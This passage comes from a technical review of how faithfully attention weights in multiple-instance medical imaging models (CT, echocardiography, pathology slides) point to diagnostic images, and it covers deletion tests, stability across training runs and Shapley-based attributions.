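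The chest and abdominal results are weaker evidence against attention than the head CT result, because the models also classified these scans poorly. ABMIL had an AUROC of 0.664 for embolism and 0.639 for abdominal injury, and a model that has learned little about a disease can't be expected to pick out the images that show it. On head CT, the model had learned to detect bleeding, or something that goes with it, and its weights were still worse than the bell curve.

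ABMIL's localization also depended heavily on the split. On head CT, the standard deviation was 0.052 for localization but only 0.009 for classification, and on chest scans the figures were 0.086 and 0.017. Three splits are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but the pattern is the same on both datasets. Models that classify about equally well can therefore have weights of very different quality, and a hospital that retrained its model on new data could get different highlighted images without noticing any change in accuracy. On abdominal scans, ABMIL's average localization score of 0.526 is less than one standard deviation above the score for uniform weights.

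### How well could the weights do?

The last row of the table estimates the best performance the embeddings allow, since no weighting can recover a lesion that the frozen encoder misses. To get this estimate, Harvey and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the slice labels, using the same embeddings. For each slice, the classifier also received a window of neighboring slices (12 on head CT, 35 on chest CT and 29 on abdominal CT) to match the average length of a lesion.

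This classifier reached 0.896 on head CT, 0.871 on chest CT and 0.717 on abdominal CT. Harvey and colleagues call these values ceilings, but they are estimates, and a different classifier might do better. ABMIL's weights covered 60% of the distance from 0.5 to the ceiling on head CT, 16% on chest CT and 12% on abdominal CT. The bell curve covered 88%, 75% and 34%, respectively.

On the head and chest scans, the embeddings contained most of the information needed to find the lesion, but training on scan labels failed to extract it. On the abdominal scans, the encoder was a large part of the problem. Part of the gap also arises because ABMIL scores each slice without its neighbors. Later training methods came much closer to the ceilings, including Normal Guidance, which pulls the weights toward a bell shape.

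Harvey and colleagues also ran the test on their synthetic data, where positive bags contain a block of 12 slightly raised values. They calculated the exact probability that each instance belongs to the block from how the data were generated, and ranking instances by this probability gave an AUROC of 0.884. Ranking them by ABMIL's weights gave 0.546, although ABMIL's AUROC for classifying the bags was 0.751, where the highest possible was 0.810.

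The bell curve scored 0.689 on the same bags, even though the blocks were equally likely to start at any position. In a bag of 30, a block of 12 can start at 19 positions. It covers instance 15 in 12 of those cases but instance 1 in only one. So a position rule can beat uniform weights just because the lesion is long, even when the disease has no preferred location.

Some of this applies only to scans made of slices. The clips of an echocardiogram do not form a continuous stack, so a long lesion gives no advantage to the clips in the middle. But the link between the patient's label and the weights can be weak outside CT too. Whenever an average over all images classifies patients almost as well as the images that show the disease would, training does little to shift weight toward those images. This is likely for echocardiograms in which many views show the disease, and less likely for a set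 of four mammograms with one visible tumor.

### Fetal hearts, heart measurements and blood cells

Studies of separate images and video frames report better agreement with experts. They are smaller, and they test different things.

Azzam and colleagues compared the frames that received the most attention in fetal heart scans to the views that cardiologists consider important. They show the top five frames for each of two healthy fetuses and two with heart disease. All 20 frames are views of the heart, mostly the four-chamber view. Across the test scans with view labels, cardiac frames received a larger share of the attention than their share of the frames. Pediatric cardiologists had labeled the views in 122 of the 177 test scans, although the caption of the plot showing these shares refers to all 177.

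Azzam and colleagues conclude that the model finds the decisive view "without being told which frames matter". This is true of the attention step, but the classifier that first removes non-cardiac frames was trained on frames labeled by view. Much of the agreement with cardiologists may come from this filter. The filter also kept only 58% of the cardiac frames in fetuses with heart disease, compared with 76% in healthy ones, so many frames of abnormal hearts never reached the attention step.

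In *ECHOTAB*, Liman, Ionac and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict measurements, such as the ejection fraction, from the views of an echocardiogram. The model has a learned query for each measurement, and each query has its own attention over the views. To check the weights, they used a public dataset of 7,144 studies from 4,514 patients. They averaged the attention over the layers and, for each measurement, selected as many of the most heavily weighted views as a cardiologist considered relevant. If the cardiologist named two views, they took the model's top two.

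The model's choice matched the cardiologist's in 16 of 20 measurement-view pairs, and every pair matched for 13 of the 16 measurements. This quantitative check counts pairs, not patients, so the thousands of studies do not make it more precise. If the 20 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% agreement would run from about 58% to 92%. The model also receives a tag that identifies each view, so it could learn a fixed table of which view goes with which measurement. Such a table would be useful for prediction but would not require attention to respond to the individual patient.

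Hehr, Sadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes*, come closest to testing whether attention finds abnormal images. They used 81,214 images of single white blood cells from 189 people, of whom 129 had one of four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukemia and 60 were healthy. The model had a separate set of attention weights for each subtype. After they trained the model, a hematologist labeled 1,983 cells from four patients by cell type and by relevance to the diagnosis. The hematologist saw the cells in random order, with no other information about them.

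In one patient with acute promyelocytic leukemia, 89% of the cells in the highest-attention quarter were relevant to the diagnosis. In the lowest-attention quarter, 77% were healthy or unrelated to leukemia, so at most 23% were relevant. A random order would have given both quarters about the same share of relevant cells. With roughly 120 cells in each quarter, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the weights clearly distinguished relevant cells from the others in this patient.

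It is much less certain how often that happens in other patients. The percentages come from one patient, and the researchers chose all four patients because the model classified them correctly and their samples were good quality. The match was weaker in the patient with a fusion of the genes *CBFB* and *MYH11*. Monocytes had the highest attention, which fits what doctors know about this subtype, but typical immature cells had low attention. Across the other patients with this fusion, some lymphocytes with high attention also influenced the classification, which Hehr and colleagues consider a weakness of the model.

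All three models also had advantages that the CT models lacked. The blood-cell encoder was trained on more than 300,000 cells labeled by type, so its embeddings already separated many of the cells that matter. The fetal model had its view filter, and the echocardiography model had view tags and an encoder trained on echocardiograms. Attention may find relevant images more easily when the embeddings already distinguish them, but none of these studies tested this.

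### The right view and the abnormal image

The fetal and echocardiography checks test whether attention selects suitable views. These views matter in both healthy and diseased hearts, so a high weight on one does not indicate that it shows a defect. Huang and colleagues similarly checked views in their work on aortic stenosis, and they trained the attention to favor the relevant ones.

A model that recognizes only the view can still score well when its weights are tested for finding abnormal images. Suppose a fetal scan has 100 frames, of which 40 show the heart and five of those show a defect. The model gives every cardiac frame a weight of 0.02 and divides the remaining 0.20 equally among the other 60 frames. These weights do not distinguish the five frames with the defect from the other 35 cardiac frames. But each of the five has a higher weight than any non-cardiac frame and ties with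 the 35, so the AUROC for finding the defect is (60 + 17.5) / 95 = 0.82.

The remedy is to compare abnormal images only with normal images of the same view. In the example, the AUROC among the cardiac frames is 0.5, which exposes the problem. *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for lesions inside an organ. It divides the average attention per unit of diseased tissue by the average attention per unit of the surrounding tissue in the same organ:

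density = (A_L / n_L) / (A_C / n_C).

A_L is the total attention on the n_L small regions that overlap the lesion, and A_C is the total on the n_C other regions of the organ. A model that finds the kidneys but not the tumor would have a density of about 1, even if nearly all its attention fell on the kidneys. The same paper also reports a simpler measure, the attention on the lesion minus the lesion's share of the whole scan, which would be well above zero for that model.

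A comparable test for an echocardiogram would measure whether images of the aortic valve that show visible disease get more weight than those that don't. This may be difficult in severe stenosis, because every good image of the valve may look abnormal. The test works better for findings that appear only at a certain angle or moment, such as a leak through a small part of a valve.

### Agreement with experts and faithfulness

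A localization score doesn't establish whether the weights explain the prediction. In mean pooling on head CT, the uniform weights describe the model's pooling exactly, yet their AUROC against the expert labels is 0.500. If a manufacturer displayed the bell curve beside the model's predictions instead, the AUROC would rise to 0.850, even though the model never used the curve.

In maximum pooling, the model takes the highest value found in any slice for each entry of the summary, so Harvey and colleagues could count what share of the 768 entries each slice supplied. When used as weights to identify slices with a bleed on head CT, these shares had an AUROC of 0.286, which means that slices without a bleed usually supplied more entries than slices with one. The model still classified scans with an AUROC of 0.888. The shares don't account for how much the classifier relies on each entry, but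 they correctly record which slices the entries came from.

Low agreement might mean that the model relies on a shortcut or that it uses real signs of disease that the experts did not mark, and one cannot tell which from the labels alone. For instance, the leukemia model of Singi and colleagues recognized most patients who had almost no blasts in their blood, so labels that marked only blasts would have made its weights look wrong.

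Even when the weights agree closely with the expert labels, they may not explain the model's decision. In the study by Hehr and colleagues, the model assigned the wrong subtype to three patients with acute promyelocytic leukemia, although it gave high attention to suspicious cells. In healthy people, cells that resembled one leukemia subtype often had high attention, but the many normal cells outweighed them in the prediction. A doctor who checked only the highlighted cells would have misunderstood the reason for the result.

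Even when the model relies on the right image, it might use the wrong part. Azzam and colleagues removed text and measurement marks from their ultrasound frames because they can identify the scanner or the hospital. Without that step, a model could give the four-chamber view a high weight but base its prediction on the marks. Liman and colleagues caution that echocardiogram views partly repeat the same information, so their model may use signals that merely correlate with a measurement.

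Harvey and colleagues say that closer agreement with expert labels does not show that the selected slices caused the prediction. Establishing that requires experiments on the model, such as deleting images.

Localization is still worth measuring if the weights are meant to help a radiologist find a bleed faster, whether or not the model used the slices with high weights. The weights then have to lead the radiologist to the bleed faster than starting at the middle slice and scrolling outward.

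### Why a few good examples are so persuasive

A doctor who knows that a patient has heart disease will tend to look for something abnormal in a highlighted image of the heart. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. Medical images encourage it because they contain so much detail that an expert can often find a plausible reason why an image was highlighted.

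The four fetal scans show how little a few examples can establish. If 95% of the frames left after filtering showed the heart, there would be a 36% chance that 20 frames drawn at random would all show it, and random weights would then look just as convincing. The actual percentage of frames showing the heart may be different, but a reader needs it to judge the pictures.

Explanations after the fact can also make a mismatch look like support. When their model chose different views from the cardiologist, Liman and colleagues called the deviations "anatomically plausible" because the chosen views also show the relevant part of the heart. For the ejection fraction, the model shifted part of its attention to the parasternal long-axis and apical three-chamber views, which show the left ventricle. But most standard views of the heart show the left ventricle, so almost any choice would have counted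 as plausible.

A few precautions make examples more informative. Harvey and colleagues displayed the weights for randomly selected scans, and on some abdominal scans every method missed the main block of injured slices. Hehr and colleagues hid the attention weights from their hematologist and shuffled the cells. Including misclassified patients would have made their design even stronger. Another precaution is to mix the highlighted images with randomly chosen ones from the same examination and ask the expert to pick out the relevant images. If the expert picks the random images about as often as the highlighted ones, the highlighting is no better than random selection.

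## Testing whether the weights reflect what the model used

To find out which images a prediction depended on, researchers have to change the weights or the images and record what happens to the prediction, because agreement with experts cannot show this. Many of the tests come from language research, where a dispute over attention weights began in 2019.

### The dispute over attention in text models

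The text models in this dispute work much like ABMIL, with words in place of images. The main difference is that ABMIL encodes each image separately, while most of the text models used a recurrent encoder. This encoder reads the whole document in both directions, so the vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, began by comparing the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to that word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, it averaged 0.37 for the gradient and about 0.30 for leaving words out. On posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were close to 0.1.

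Jain and Wallace then shuffled each document's weights 100 times without changing the word vectors. The prediction often hardly moved, even in documents where one word had held much of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found them for many documents. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when that weight was moved to "was". They concluded that highlighting heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction is misleading.

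When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, as ABMIL does with images, the correlation between the attention weights and the gradient rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews, and from about 0.42 to 0.81 on hospital discharge summaries of patients with anemia. Their strongest evidence that attention weights don't reflect what a model used therefore concerns models that mix the inputs before weighting them, such as transformers.

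The higher correlations are still weak support for ABMIL's weights. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed the gradient. For a separately encoded word, that gradient is proportional to the word's weight, so some of the agreement is automatic. They also used only the size of each effect, so the correlation does not show whether a word raised or lowered the prediction.

It is unsurprising that other pooling weights can produce the same prediction, because with a linear classifier the logit is the weighted average of the image evidence, and many sets of weights give the same average. In the example with four images, weights of 0, 0.392, 0.304 and 0.304 also give a logit of 0.569, even though image 1 originally had 61% of the weight.

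Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights for each document separately. A real model computes its weights from parameters that it shares across all documents. ABMIL could produce the alternative weights above only with a different V or w, which would also change the weights for other patients' images.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. For each document, the loss was the difference between the two models' predictions minus λ times a measure of how much their attention weights differed, where λ sets the balance between the two aims. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention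 weights differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69.

They then used both sets of weights to average word vectors in a simpler model that encodes each word separately. The original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, uniform weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700. So the original weights carried information about which words matter for the label. But this doesn't show that they explain the original model's predictions, because the second model, which produced the alternative weights, predicted just as well with very different weights.

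Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with uniform weights. On news articles these had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for attention, and they dropped such tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This argument is about whether a task requires attention, and it would rule out many of the brain scan tasks on which averaging matched ABMIL. However, a trained ABMIL model still computes its prediction from its attention weights, even if another model could have done as well without them.

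Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or a faithful one. Later work did not settle the matter for all tasks. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) studied classification problems in which only a small, unknown part of the input determines the answer, which is close to the standard assumption of MIL. They showed that training can produce attention models that are accurate but not interpretable, and that methods which encourage sparse weights help prevent this. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work which found that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the language task.

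The most useful experiment for pooling over images comes from Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set the weight of one or more items to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In ABMIL, setting an image's weight to zero and rescaling the rest is equivalent to removing the image from the examination, because the other images' scores do not depend on it. This equivalence does not hold in a transformer, where the other vectors may already contain information from the removed image.

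Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that weighted the sentences of a document, in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith say this is partly because the evidence is spread across the document.

They also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked the items by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, but the product was often better still.

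For a two-class ABMIL model with a linear classifier, the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight a_k is the image evidence e_k, so weight times gradient is the image's contribution. These experiments therefore support ranking images by contribution rather than by weight, even when the encoder processes each input alone.

### Removing one image

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the effect of removing an image. Suppose the image has weight a and evidence e, and the logit of the whole examination is S. The remaining images keep their scores, so each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The new logit is

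S′ = (S − a·e) / (1 − a),

and subtracting S gives the change:

S′ − S = a/(1 − a) × (S − e).

The formula also holds for a classifier with a constant b, as long as the evidence includes b. In the four-image example, where S is 0.569 and b is 0, it gives these results:

| Removed image | Weight | Image evidence | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.64 |
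| 1 | 0.610 | +0.1 | +0.735 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.225 | +3 | −0.704 | 0.47 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.083 | −1 | +0.141 | 0.67 |

Removing image 1 raises the risk from 64% to 79%, because image 1 is nearly neutral and was diluting the strong evidence in image 2. A doctor who saw image 1 highlighted beside the 64% risk would probably expect its removal to lower the risk. Removing image 2 lowers the risk to 47%, which changes the diagnosis if the threshold is 50%.

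The weight carries some information here, since removing image 1 changes the logit slightly more than removing image 2 does. It identifies an influential image but doesn't show whether that image raises or lowers the logit. These weights would therefore score well on a test that measures only the size of the change, but not on one that accounts for direction.

The factor a/(1 − a) limits how much removing one image can change the logit. It is 9 for a weight of 0.9 and 1 for a weight of 0.5, but only 1/67 for an image of average weight in an echocardiogram of 68 images. Removing such an image moves the logit by 0.045 if its evidence is 3 points away from S. Removing an image whose evidence equals S doesn't change the logit, whatever the image's weight.

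### Deletion curves and the area between them

A full *deletion test* removes all the images in order of claimed importance and records the prediction after each step. If the ranking is faithful, removing the most important images first should make the prediction fall quickly, and removing the least important first should keep it high for longer. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use both orders. They sort a slide's patches by importance, divide them into 100 groups of equal size and remove one group at a time. If f(X_m) is the prediction after m removals, the average height of the curve is

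A = (1/100) × Σ f(X_m), for m from 0 to 100.

The *symmetric relevance gain* (SRG) is the difference between the two curves:

SRG = A(least important first) − A(most important first).

A higher value means a more faithful ranking. An examination with few images does not need groups, so the tester can remove one image at a time and replace 100 with K. For the four-image example, the probabilities are:

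| Images removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight first | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lowest weight first | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Highest evidence first | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lowest evidence first | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Both removal orders start and end with the same images, so the difference between them is zero at those two points. When the images are ranked by weight, the three remaining differences are −0.12, 0.44 and 0.26, and dividing their sum by 4 gives an SRG of 0.14. Ranking by evidence gives 0.33, the highest value possible for these four images.

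A random order has an average SRG of 0, because its reverse is also a random order. But the SRG of a single random order varies widely when there are few images. In this example, a third of random orders do at least as well as attention, so attention's score of 0.14 is almost no evidence by itself that the weights reflect what the model used. The tester needs many patients and should average the SRG over many random orders for each.

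The result also depends on which output the tester tracks. Suppose the evidence of every image in the example had the opposite sign, so that the model predicted a 36% risk. The attention weights would be the same, but their SRG would be −0.14, because removing the images with evidence against disease would raise the predicted risk. Ranking by evidence would still score 0.33. If the tester tracked the probability of the predicted class instead of the probability of disease, the SRG for attention would again be 0.14. Testers should therefore report which output they tracked in a deletion test. Otherwise, attention may look worse in healthy patients simply because its weights have no sign.

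Every ranking method produces a score for every patient, so the comparison should be paired. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. It sorts the n differences between two methods by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks W of those that favor one method. The effect size is

r = z/√n, where z = (W − n(n+1)/4) / √(n(n+1)(2n+1)/24).

They treat an r below 0.2 as negligible and above 0.5 as strong. If one method scored higher in every one of 100 patients, r would be 0.87. They also rank the methods within each slide and average the ranks, which shows whether one method is consistently better even if the differences are small.

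### Whether a shortened examination is a natural input

A deletion test is hard to interpret if the training data contained nothing like the shortened examination. The prediction might change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the removed image was important. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason. Without rescaling, the summary would shrink toward zero in a way that never happened during training.

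Testing explanations of single images is harder, because covering part of a tissue image with a solid color creates an object that does not occur in tissue. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with neighboring tissue instead. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that deletion in MIL avoids this problem because the model accepts bags of any size, so the tester can leave patches out.

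This argument is convincing for the first few removals. A thyroid examination with two images instead of three is ordinary, and so is an echocardiogram with 60 images instead of 68. Late in the test, however, the remaining images may form an examination that no operator would record, such as an echocardiogram in which no view shows the aortic valve. A model can accept such an input but may handle it poorly, especially if it was trained on much larger bags.

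ABMIL should handle the removal of an image better than a transformer, because it scores each image separately. But bag size still affects its weights, and a nonlinear classifier may give odd results for summaries unlike those in its training data. If the tester replaces the image with a blank, the model also has to mask the blank.

One control is to remove images at random from the test examinations and measure the AUROC at each length. If the model still ranks patients well with half of the images missing, the first half of the deletion curve is easier to trust. Another control is to remove random images of the same view as the highlighted ones, which separates the effect of losing a particular image from the effect of losing any image of the valve.

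Innani and colleagues also recommend *remove and retrain* (ROAR), in which the researcher removes the highly ranked inputs from the training and test data and trains a new model. Training on the shortened input makes it normal for the new model, but this model can also learn to use images that the old one ignored. The result therefore depends on whether useful information remains, and not only on what the original model relied on.

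### How redundant images hide importance

If several images show the same finding, removing one of them barely changes the prediction, even if the finding decides the diagnosis. With ten copies of image 2 in the four-image example, the probability of disease is 0.90. Removing one copy lowers it only to 0.89, but removing all ten lowers it to 0.47, the same as removing image 2 from the original examination.

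The deletion formula also works for groups of images if a is the group's total weight and e is its weighted average evidence. The ten copies have a total weight of 0.743 and an average evidence of 3, so removing them changes the logit by −2.33. For ultrasound, it makes sense to remove whole clips, or all recordings of one view, as well as single frames.

Redundancy affects the whole deletion curve too. When nearly every image shows the disease, the prediction stays high until few images remain, regardless of the order in which they are deleted, and all methods score close to a random ranking. A low SRG for attention then does not mean that attention is worse than the other methods. The tester can check this by scoring another ranking, such as the ranking by image evidence, on the same patients. If that ranking also scores close to zero, the examinations are too redundant for the test to separate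 the methods.

Redundancy also means that a display of the top few images may be correct but incomplete. A second clip of the same leaking valve may have a low weight and still be enough on its own for the same diagnosis.

Even without duplicates, the effect of removing an image depends on which images have already been removed. In the four-image example, ranking the images by how far the logit falls when each is removed alone puts image 2 first and image 1 last. This ranking correctly predicts the effect of every first removal, but its SRG is 0.28, lower than the 0.33 of the ranking by evidence. Removing image 1 first raises the prediction, but once image 2 is gone, image 1 is the best remaining evidence for disease, and removing it lowers the prediction.

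### A large test on pathology slides

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied the deletion test to models for ten prediction tasks on tissue slides. Four were classification tasks: detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting papillomavirus infection in head and neck tumors, and predicting a mutation of the gene *TP53* in lung cancer. Two were regression tasks on breast cancer slides, predicting the activity of the gene *AURKA* and a score of how poorly a tumor repairs its DNA. The other four were to predict survival in breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer.

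For each task, they trained models with two frozen encoders and three types of pooling (ABMIL, a transformer and a Mamba-based model), which gave 60 combinations of task, encoder and pooling. The tasks ranged from very easy to hard, with an average AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 for detecting cancer in lymph nodes and 0.62 to 0.71 for the *TP53* mutation.

They compared six ways to rank the patches, plus a random ranking:

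| Method | Basis of the ranking | Mean rank (1 is best, 7 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The model's output for one patch alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The output, passed backward through the layers | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | Gradients summed along a path from an empty input | 2.8 |
| Attention, gradient times input, squared gradient | The weights, or simple gradients | 4.4 to 5.9 |

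Single-patch scoring, LRP and IG beat the other three methods with strong effect sizes. Attention and the two simple gradient methods generally grouped with the random ranking. The seven mean ranks must add up to 28, so the random ranking averaged between about 5.1 and 6.6, which overlaps the range for attention.

The results also depended on the model. Single-patch scoring did best for ABMIL and the Mamba models, and LRP for transformers, where each patch's vector also contains information from other patches. In one ABMIL model for the DNA repair score, attention was no more faithful than a random ranking on many slides.

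Attention did better in classification than in regression or survival prediction. In the lymph node task with ABMIL, the differences between attention, IG and the two simple gradient methods were not statistically significant. This task fits the standard MIL assumption, so heavily weighted patches are likely to be evidence for the predicted class.

Attention weights have no sign, which may partly explain their weak results in the other tasks. If high-risk and low-risk patients are about equally common, the positive and negative SRG values could largely cancel out, even if the model uses the highlighted patches in every patient. The benchmark therefore shows that attention is a poor ranking of evidence *for* an output, although people often read it that way. It gives weaker support for the claim that the highlighted patches have little influence of any kind.

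An earlier deletion test from the same research group supports this distinction. Hense and colleagues removed the most important patches first and used only slides that the model had classified correctly. They recorded the area under the curve of the prediction, so lower values are better. For ABMIL, the averages were:

| Ranking | Lymph node cancer | Lung cancer type | Papillomavirus | *TP53* mutation |
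|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Single | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Attention was clearly better than random in three of the four tasks, so the weights contained some information about what the model used. The other two methods were better than attention in every task. The encoder differed from those in the later benchmark, which may also have contributed to the contrast.

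The same group proposed using LRP for these models, so it had a reason to want LRP to do well. It is therefore reassuring that the simplest method, scoring one patch alone, ranked first in the larger benchmark. This result also fits how ABMIL works with a linear classifier, where the output for one image alone is its image evidence.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast tissue, then compared the patch scores with separate measurements of where the gene was active. For the gene *FASN*, scores from single-patch scoring, LRP and IG had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. The correlations for attention were consistently lower. With only four patients, this comparison is more a demonstration than a test, but it suggests that the more faithful rankings can also be more useful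 for biological discovery.

All of this evidence comes from slides, where each deletion step removes 1% of what may be thousands of patches. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues expect their procedure to transfer directly to radiology and other fields, and it should, since it needs only a model that accepts bags of different sizes. The ranking of methods may not transfer, because an echocardiogram has far fewer images, many of them nearly identical, and losing one view can remove all the evidence about a valve. The weights' lack of a sign is a problem in any kind of bag. A hospital that wants to display weights for its own ultrasound model can run the deletion test on its own patients without labels for individual images.

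### Whether retrained models choose the same images

Attention weights can also change when researchers train the same model again, because each run starts from different random values and processes the patients in a different order.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their text model with eight random seeds. The attention weights changed little between runs on short film reviews. They varied a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, perhaps because no particular word shows that a patient does not have the disease. Attention pooling over a healthy examination is similar, since no particular image shows that disease is absent. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found unstable attention in text models and warned against using it to interpret them. Averaging the model's parameters over the course of training made the attention weights more consistent.

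In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017), Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues studied the stability of instance labels in medical images, using older MIL classifiers without attention. They trained each classifier ten times, each time on a random 80% of the training patients. One dataset contained lung CT scans from people with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with 50 small regions per scan.

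All ten versions of a classifier correctly classified one patient's scan as diseased, but they differed in which regions they marked as abnormal. Several regions with emphysema, a visible form of lung damage, were positive in some versions and negative in others, and one was negative in all ten. Across the datasets, the most accurate classifier was often not the most stable, so choosing a model by accuracy alone may result in unreliable highlighting.

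To measure stability, Cheplygina and colleagues divide the number of instances that both versions flag by the number that at least one version flags. Suppose two versions each flag 10 of the 68 images in an echocardiogram and agree on 6. Together they flag 14 different images, so the stability is 6/14, or 0.43. Two random selections of 10 images would have a stability of about 0.08. If the images that neither version flags also counted as agreement, the result would be 60/68, or 0.88, and the versions would look far more consistent than they are.

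Training runs with similar localization scores can still rank different images highest. Keshvarikhojasteh (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification*, trained ABMIL with five seeds to detect cancer in lymph node slides. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding cancerous patches averaged 0.585, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Two runs could still reach the same score by finding different parts of the tumor. ACMIL, another attention model, had almost the same average (0.586) but a standard deviation of 0.049, so how consistent the scores are also depends on the model's design.

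Stability and faithfulness are separate properties. If two clips show the same leaking valve, one model may rely mainly on the first and a retrained model on the second. Each model's weights could be faithful, even though they highlight different clips. Conversely, a model that always gives the most weight to the four-chamber view would have very stable weights, even if its predictions depended on other views.

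Training five or more models with different seeds, and again on different subsets of patients, would show how much the highlighted images change. The overlap between models' highlighted images is most informative within each view, because models that all give one view high weight can otherwise seem to agree about individual images. It would also help to compare the stability of the weights with that of each image's contribution to the prediction, since two models can differ in their scores and evidence and still agree on the contributions.

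## Finding image-level evidence without attention weights

A model that accepts examinations of any size can also make predictions from only some of an examination's images. Several methods assign each image a value, either by using these partial predictions or by tracing the prediction back through the network. They work on models that are already trained, and most produce signed values, unlike attention weights. Different methods can give the same image different values because they measure different things.

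### Running the model on one image alone

The simplest method presents each image to the model as if it were the whole examination and records the output. In ABMIL, a lone image gets a weight of 1, so with a linear classifier the output is its image evidence. In the four-image example, the outputs are +0.1, +3, −1 and −1. Once the encoder has processed the images, the method needs K runs of the pooling and the classifier, each on one embedding.

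According to *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, single-image scores cannot show evidence against a class, because a probability is never negative. With two classes, converting the probability to a logit allows negative scores, so a 27% risk becomes about −1.

Single-image scoring fails when images matter only together. In the earlier example with two findings, the logit is 8 × min(z_1, z_2) − 2, and images A and B, with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), each show one finding. Suppose the examination also has an image C, with faint signs of both findings and the embedding (0.3, 0.3). With equal weights, the summary is (0.43, 0.43), so the logit is 1.47 and the probability is 81%. Alone, A and B each give a logit of −2 and C gives 0.4, so the method ranks C first. Yet removing C would raise the examination's logit to 2, while removing either A or B would lower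 it to −0.8.

A bag of one can also be an unfamiliar input. Hense and colleagues found this with the tumor slide that their transformer wrongly classified as negative for papillomavirus. The transformer scored the whole slide close to 0, but scored every patch on its own between 0.95 and 0.97. Thyroid examinations often have only one or two images, so a thyroid model should handle single images better than a slide model does.

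The opposite procedure, removing one image at a time, correctly ranks A and B above C, but removing an important image can have little effect on the prediction if other images contain the same evidence.

### Removing groups of images

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take into account every group that an image could join. If F(G) is the model's logit for a group G of images, the value of image k is

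φ_k = Σ_G [|G|! (K − |G| − 1)! / K!] × [F(G ∪ {k}) − F(G)],

where |G| is the number of images in G and the sum runs over all groups without image k. An equivalent procedure adds the images one at a time in random order, records the change in the logit when image k joins, and averages over all orders. The values add up to the logit of the full examination minus the logit for no images at all. The tester has to choose that last number, because ABMIL has no output for an empty examination.

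With 0 as the starting point, the four images in the example get values of −0.30, +1.79, −0.46 and −0.46. Image 1's value is negative because it takes weight away from image 2 whenever both are in the group.

If the logit for no images is −2 in the example with two findings, A and B get 1.22 each and C gets 1.02. This is a better ranking than single-image scoring gave, but it does not reveal that A and B depend on each other. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the methods they tested, which measure only the contributions of separate patches. A tester can measure the interaction of a pair directly as

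F({A, B}) − F({A}) − F({B}) + F(∅) = 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4,

where ∅ stands for no images. A result of 0 would mean that the effects of A and B simply add up.

Each additional image doubles the number of possible groups. Four images form 16 groups, 20 images form about a million, and 68 images form about 3 × 10^20. One way to reduce this number is to treat several images as a unit. Innani and colleagues recommend units with a biological meaning, such as cells or glands. For an echocardiogram, the clips or views would be natural units, and eight views form only 256 groups.

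A shortcut that needs fewer runs averages an image's single-image score and the fall in the logit when that image is removed. These are the two extreme cases in the Shapley calculation, in which the image is added to the group first or last. In the four-image example, the shortcut gives −0.32, +1.85, −0.57 and −0.57, which are close to the Shapley values. For 68 images, it takes 137 runs.

Sampling is another option. The tester draws random groups, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula

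g = φ_0 + Σ_k φ_k z_k,

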